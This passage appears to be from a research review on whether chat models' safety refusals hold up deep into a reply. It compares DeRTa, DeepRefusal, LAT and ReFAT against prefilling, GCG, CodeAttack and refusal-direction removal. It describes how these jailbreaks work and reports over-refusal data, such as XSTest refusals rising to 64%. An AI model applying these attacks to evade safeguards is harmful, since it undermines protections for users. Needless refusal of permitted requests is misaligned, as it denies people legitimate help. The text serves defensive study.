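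A module can work against many kinds of jailbreak at one token position and still fail at another. Suppose some coordinate z of the last token's state is 2 for every kind of jailbreak and 0 for all other prompts, and the module pushes the state towards refusal by an amount equal to z. The module would stop all six attacks used to test SafeInt and leave harmless requests alone. But if the token just before the last is a template marker where z is 2 for every prompt, the same module applied there would push harmless requests towards refusal as strongly as jailbreaks.

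The position of the attack text varies between methods. GCG puts its tokens after the request, while DeepInception wraps a story around it. SafeInt's results on both suggest that a last-token module can defend against attacks whose tokens it doesn't edit, as long as those tokens affect the last token in a recognisable way. This is evidence about downstream influence, and it makes covering every position look less necessary in chat models than in He and colleagues' classifiers.

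There is reason to expect a copied SafeInt module to be useless at many earlier tokens in a suffix attack. If a harmful request occupies positions 1 to 20 and a GCG suffix occupies positions 21 to 40, causal attention prevents the suffix from affecting the hidden states at the first 20 positions. The module would therefore make the same edits there as it would for the plain request, which the model already refuses. It would also make the same edits for a harmless request that opens with the same words, up to the point where the wording diverges.

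## Training chat models to refuse at any point in a response

SafeInt and the constitutional adapters edit hidden states while the model runs. More often, developers fine-tune the model's weights on harmful requests paired with refusals. The new weights process every token of the prompt and the reply, but the training examples usually contain a refusal only at the start of the reply. A second test of position is therefore whether a model that has learned to refuse at the first word of its reply will also refuse at the fiftieth.

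The comparison with ReFT is loose because fine-tuning can change every layer, while a ReFT module edits a few directions in one layer. But the problem resembles transferring a module to a new position, because what the model learned from refusals at the start of a reply has to work, unchanged, at later tokens where the training data contained no refusals.

If a model fails to refuse later in a reply, an attacker can exploit this with a prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the start of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. This requires control over the reply's text, which anyone running an open-weight model has.

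### Shallow safety alignment

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training can take a shortcut by changing the model's output probabilities mainly for the first few tokens of the reply. They call this shallow safety alignment and argue that it helps explain why simple attacks work and why further fine-tuning, even on harmless data, can remove a model's refusals.

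The evidence comes from Gemma and Llama 2, which Qi and colleagues chose because they considered the safety training of these models closest to that of leading proprietary models. They compared the next-token probabilities of each model's base and safety-trained versions using KL divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. Suppose that at the first token of a reply, the base model gives refusal a probability of 0.1 and compliance 0.9, and that safety training swaps these values. The divergence is

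0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) = 1.76

Qi and colleagues found that safety training affects early tokens far more than later ones. In a hypothetical example, training might raise the probability of refusal fifty tokens into a harmful answer only from 0.10 to 0.12, a divergence of about 0.002.

Refusals also cluster at the start of real replies. In *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025) ran six kinds of jailbreak against two Llama 3 chat models, with 800 attacked requests for each. Of the 8B model's 480 refusals, 478 began within the first five tokens, as did 441 of the 70B model's 443.

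Late refusals could be rare only because a model that recognises a harmful request usually refuses immediately. Prefilling rules out this explanation by supplying the opening of the response, so the model can only refuse later. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested prefilling on 100 harmful requests and found that attacks succeeded more often as the supplied opening grew longer.

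Qi and colleagues' main remedy is to train on replies that begin with a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal, which they report improves robustness against some common attacks. They also propose a fine-tuning objective that limits changes to the first tokens' probabilities. This protects existing refusals from further fine-tuning but doesn't extend them to later tokens. Co-author Prateek Mittal says in Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deeper alignment is necessary for more robust defences but not sufficient. Two later studies that retested the main remedy support this caution.

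### DeRTa: refusal at every token of a harmful answer

Yuan and colleagues' method, Decoupled Refusal Training (DeRTa), has two parts. Let x be a harmful request, s a refusal, and a₁, a₂, … the tokens of a harmful answer. The loss for one example is

−log P(s | x, a₁…aₖ) − Σₜ log P("sorry" | x, a₁…aₜ₋₁)

The first term trains the model to produce the whole refusal after k tokens of the harmful answer, where k is random and can be zero. This is essentially Qi and colleagues' remedy. The second term trains the model to say "sorry" at every position in that answer. For a 100-token answer, the first term trains one switch from harm to refusal, while the second trains 100. Neither term rewards the model for writing the harmful tokens.

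The training data contained 3,000 harmful requests alongside 60,000 ordinary instructions. Yuan and colleagues then attacked the models with 200 harmful questions (50 for PAIR and AutoDAN) and judged the replies by hand. These are the attack success rates for Llama-3-70B, trained from its base version:

| Attack | Ordinary refusal training | First term only | Second term only | Both terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
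| CompletingAttack | 95% | 25% | 5% | 4% |
| AutoDAN | 74% | 36% | 12% | 2% |
| SelfCipher | 51.5% | 21.5% | 0% | 0% |
| JailbreakChat | 41% | 35.5% | 6.5% | 1.5% |
| PAIR | 76% | 78% | 36% | 24% |
| CodeAttack | 86% | 88% | 28% | 21.5% |

CompletingAttack removes the chat formatting, so the model treats the request as text to continue. Training on harmful openings alone stopped most of these attacks, but it made no difference to CodeAttack, in which the harmful request emerges as the model completes code. The six results in the "first term only" column are identical to those Yuan and colleagues report for Qi and colleagues' remedy, so both sets probably come from the same run.

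Adding the second term had a much larger effect, but this term changes several things at once. It covers every position in the harmful answer, gives many more examples of switching to a refusal, and concentrates the training on a single word, "sorry". A fairer test of position would keep the number of "sorry" targets fixed and vary only where they occur. For instance, one model could train on ten targets at the start of each harmful answer and another on ten spread throughout it.

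Yuan and colleagues tested whether training on the harmful answers was enough by using the same data for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one reply over another. CodeAttack still succeeded 87.5% of the time and CompletingAttack 85%. The harmful text alone therefore doesn't explain DeRTa's results, though DPO also uses a different loss function.

With DeRTa and its variants, 50% to 55% of refusals in safe replies began after the start of the reply, compared with about 20% with ordinary refusal training. In models trained with the second term, 22.3% of responses contained a refusal beyond the thirtieth token.

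A late refusal is little use if the model has already given dangerous instructions. Yuan and colleagues tested for this by also counting a reply as a successful attack if it contained any harmful step. The average success rate rose only from 8.8% to 9.5%, so the model usually refused before giving any harmful information. In CodeAttack, the opening tokens may be harmless code, and waiting lets the model see what the task involves.

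DeRTa also greatly increased unnecessary refusals. On XSTest's safe prompts, the refusal rate rose from 18.8% with ordinary refusal training to 64.0% with DeRTa. Adding 200 XSTest examples to the training data lowered the rate to 18.0% on the remaining examples, but average attack success rose from 8.8% to 13.2%.

DeRTa also helped a model that already had extensive safety training. On the official Llama-3-70B-Instruct, it cut the average success rate of the six attacks from 34.9% to 2.2%, and that of CodeAttack from 80.5% to 5.5%.

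### DeepRefusal: perturbing hidden states at random positions

DeRTa changes the text that the model trains on. Xie and colleagues' method, DeepRefusal, also perturbs hidden states during training, by removing the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues identified. The model has to learn to refuse without relying on that direction. At layer l and token t, the perturbed state is

h′ = h − Q_l M_l,t (r̂ᵀh)r̂

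Q_l and M_l,t are independent random switches, each equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Removal happens only when both equal 1, so at p = 0.5 it affects a quarter of the layer–token combinations on average. Xie and colleagues apply removal to the residual stream and to the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks.

Token positions in the equations span both the prompt and the reply, and the training algorithm goes through every layer and every token position. One passage describes the random choice of tokens as applying to the model's output, but the algorithm isn't restricted to the output. The random removal happens only during training.

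DeepRefusal also uses Qi and colleagues' remedy. Some training replies begin with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. This makes the full method's results difficult to interpret, but two of the baselines and an ablation allow the ingredients to be separated. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Training | Prefilling | CodeAttack | GCG | Removal of the refusal direction |
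|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 86.8% | 87.1% | 24% | 92.5% |
| Refusals only | 82.7% | 58.8% | 62% | 83.5% |
| Refusals and harmful openings | 3.0% | 46.7% | 50% | 77.7% |
| Refusals and random removal | 83.7% | 5.2% | 50% | 0.0% |
| All three (DeepRefusal) | 0.4% | 0.2% | 2% | 0.2% |

Nearly all the protection against prefilling came from training on harmful openings, which cut the attack's success rate from 82.7% to 3.0% without perturbing hidden states. Random removal at every token gave no protection against prefilling, but it provided most of the protection against CodeAttack and direct removal of the refusal direction. Defending against GCG required both methods, since either one alone left the attack with a 50% success rate.

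When the training data had no harmful openings, perturbing the hidden states at token 20 did not prepare the model for a prefilling attack at token 20. Every training reply to a harmful request was a refusal from its first token, so the perturbations at later positions acted on hidden states produced by refusal text. In a prefilling attack, the same positions hold a compliant answer, with different hidden states.

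Another ablation complicates this explanation. Xie and colleagues replaced the fixed refusal direction with one that they recalculated during training. This version presumably kept the harmful openings, since they list dropping those as a separate change, yet prefilling succeeded 76.2% of the time. They had found that recalculated directions changed a lot and often failed to control refusal, so harmful openings may work only when the rest of the training is stable.

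Xie and colleagues also varied p, and the main drawback of a high value was more unnecessary refusals. The refusal rate on harmless prompts was 20.0% with harmful openings and no random removal, 28.5% at p = 0.5 and 49.5% at p = 1. However, changing p changes how often both layers and tokens are affected. They report no version that perturbs only the prompt, only the reply or only the last token, so the benefit of covering every position remains unknown.

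Results also varied between models. After DeepRefusal training, CodeAttack still succeeded against Mistral-7B 73.5% of the time, compared with 15.4% after Circuit Breaker training, which suppresses harmful hidden states. On Llama-2-7B, attacks that removed the refusal direction succeeded 36.9% of the time.

### Perturbations confined to the prompt

In targeted LAT, Sheshadri and colleagues perturb the prompt's hidden states but not the reply's, because the simulated attacker aims for a harmful reply while the model is trained to give a refusal, and the two contain different tokens. They perturb the prompt at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, and also in the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer.

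Their tests include prefilling, so the attack reaches positions that the training perturbations did not. These are the 2024 success rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaged over three training runs for each method:

| Training | Prefilling | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 19.7% | 8.9% |
| Refusal training | 13.5% | 3.9% | 14.3% |
| Refusal training with both kinds of perturbation | 6.8% | 0.9% | 3.3% |

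Training against perturbations halved the success rate of prefilling attacks, from 13.5% to 6.8%. The difference is about 2.5 standard errors, suggestive but not conclusive with three runs. If the effect is real, training against perturbations in the prompt can help the model recover later, after the attacker has written the start of the reply.

But ordinary refusal training accounted for 35 of the 42 percentage points of improvement, before Sheshadri and colleagues added any perturbations. Their version of refusal training rewards refusals and also has an "away" loss, which lowers the probability of a harmful answer and applies throughout that answer. The model therefore received a training signal at later response positions, even though the perturbations stayed in the prompt.

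Xie and colleagues' refusal training rewards only refusals, and it barely lowered the success rate of prefilling attacks, from 86.8% to 82.7%. The two teams used different data and graders, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the contrast suggests that the away loss matters a lot. Training models with and without the away loss, and with and without prompt perturbations, would show how much each contributes.

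Later evaluations partly support the 2024 results. When Xie and colleagues tested LAT on Llama-3-8B, prefilling never succeeded, but CodeAttack succeeded 49.2% of the time and removing the refusal direction succeeded 91.0% of the time. A model that is protected later in its reply can therefore still be vulnerable to other kinds of attack.

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues also tested the LAT model that Sheshadri and colleagues released, in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (2024). GCG succeeded against it 9.1% of the time and PAIR 20.7%, well above the original figures. Yu and colleagues used different requests and averaged the verdicts of three automated judges, so the higher rates may not mean the attacks were stronger.

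### Which tokens ReFAT perturbs

Yu and colleagues' own method, refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), avoids LAT's compute-intensive inner search. They compared the hidden states of harmful requests before and after successful jailbreaks, and found that the jailbreaks tended to move the states against the refusal direction. ReFAT simulates this effect in half of the harmful training examples by subtracting the difference between the average states for harmful and harmless requests. The model learns to refuse anyway.

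The paper is less clear about which tokens the subtraction affects. It defines H(x) as the hidden states of the last token in the user's turn, and the training formula subtracts the refusal feature from H(x). If the formula is taken literally, the perturbation affects one token across many layers. But elsewhere Yu and colleagues describe removing the feature from the representations of the whole harmful instruction. On either reading, the perturbation applies only to prompt tokens, and the refusal begins at the start of the reply.

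On Llama-3-8B, ReFAT lowered the success rate of GCG from 27.1% to 13.3%, of PAIR from 29.9% to 11.5%, and of directly removing the refusal direction from 53.3% to 10.4%. In the same tests, LAT did better than ReFAT against GCG but worse against the other two attacks. The tests didn't include a prefilling attack, so they don't measure how well ReFAT protects later positions.

A few examples suggest that training that perturbs only the prompt might offer some protection later in the response. When Yu and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the original Llama model, it opened with a cheerful remark and then gave harmful instructions. The ReFAT model also opened with a cheerful remark, but then refused. However, these examples are hand-picked, and the model wrote the opening itself. An opening supplied by an attacker could contain harmful instructions and be harder to recover from.

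In one ablation, Xie and colleagues recalculated refusal directions, a technique taken from ReFAT, and the defence still failed against prefilling. This gives some reason to doubt that ReFAT works against prefilling, but the ablation didn't test ReFAT itself, which uses a different training procedure and different data. Running Yu and colleagues' trained models on prefilled replies of several lengths would answer the question directly.

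### Measurements further into the reply

These studies mostly report one success rate for prefilling, which can hide that a defence works after ten tokens but fails after a hundred. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged training method with standard DPO by measuring how strongly each suppresses the tokens of unsafe answers at each token position up to 128.

Across three models, average suppression between positions 20 and 100 was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged method, or 2.7 times as high. The paper describes this as deeper alignment and links it to better resistance to prefilling. But total suppression over all positions roughly tripled, so these totals don't indicate that a larger share of the staged method's effect lies deep in the reply. The method made training stronger at almost every position, and a stronger version of standard DPO might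 achieve some of the same increase.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a defence in which the model decides whether to refuse before writing its reply. To test it, the researchers forced the decision to be a refusal, supplied the first k tokens of a real harmful reply, and let the model continue. Without the training, a handful of supplied tokens removed most of the protection. Training helped Llama considerably, and its protection declined gradually as k grew. Qwen3 gained little, and at larger k its trained and untrained versions performed about the same.

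Protection eventually declined in every case. *ShallowDefend* presents this as a limit of the method and assumes an attacker who controls only the user's messages. The assumption is reasonable for a chat service that doesn't let users write the reply, but not for an open-weight model. Llama and Qwen3 also differed, so depth measured on one model family doesn't reliably predict depth in another.

### Position or preceding text

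Later in a reply, the context already contains part of an answer, and a language model tends to continue in keeping with what it has written. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) uses this tendency to explain why safety training stays shallow. It also finds that harmful text can redirect a reply even after the model has begun to refuse. An early refusal therefore doesn't guarantee that the rest of the reply will be safe, and the content of the preceding text seems to matter more than how many tokens came before.

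This fits the results for the constitutional adapters, which kept working when Lowet and Kurzeja moved a jailbreak thousands of tokens further into the context. It also fits the DeepRefusal ablation, in which perturbing later tokens of ordinary refusals didn't help against prefilling. A ReFT module could likewise fail in the middle of a harmful reply because the hidden states there differ from those at the end of a prompt, even if the change in position number isn't itself a problem.

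The type of token matters too. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the template tokens that normally introduce the assistant's reply into the middle of the reply, then trained simple classifiers to detect harmfulness from the hidden states at those tokens. The inserted tokens gave a much clearer signal than the last token the model had written, and the signal strengthened as the reply grew longer. Even a single inserted template token worked far better than a line break.

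This suggests that a developer could use a last-token module such as SafeInt's during a reply by inserting the template token it was trained on and applying it there, rather than to ordinary words. The hidden state might then be closer to those seen in training. But the experiment measured how easily a classifier could detect harm, not whether an edit at that token would stop it. Tang and colleagues' work on answer letters showed that the best token for detecting information isn't necessarily the best one to edit.

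Varying where refusals occur in training has made models much more resistant to attacks, most clearly those that supply or force the start of an answer. In Xie and colleagues' tests, adding harmful openings to the training responses reduced the success rate of prefilling attacks by 80 percentage points, with the same requests and base model. This is strong evidence that training only on immediate refusals leaves models vulnerable at later positions. It is weaker evidence about the effect of position alone, because the change also gave the model harmful text to recover from and made training more like the test.

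An experiment closer to module transfer would train the model at some positions and test it at others. DeepRefusal's harmful openings always have 20 to 25 tokens, so researchers could test the trained model with openings of 5, 50 and 200 tokens from the same answers. If it refused as reliably at 200 tokens as at 20, the behaviour would have transferred to later positions. If it failed, replacing some of the training examples with 200-token ones would show whether the problem was a lack of training at that length. Any success would come from weight changes throughout the model, and a module that edits 64 directions in one layer might not be able to reproduce it.
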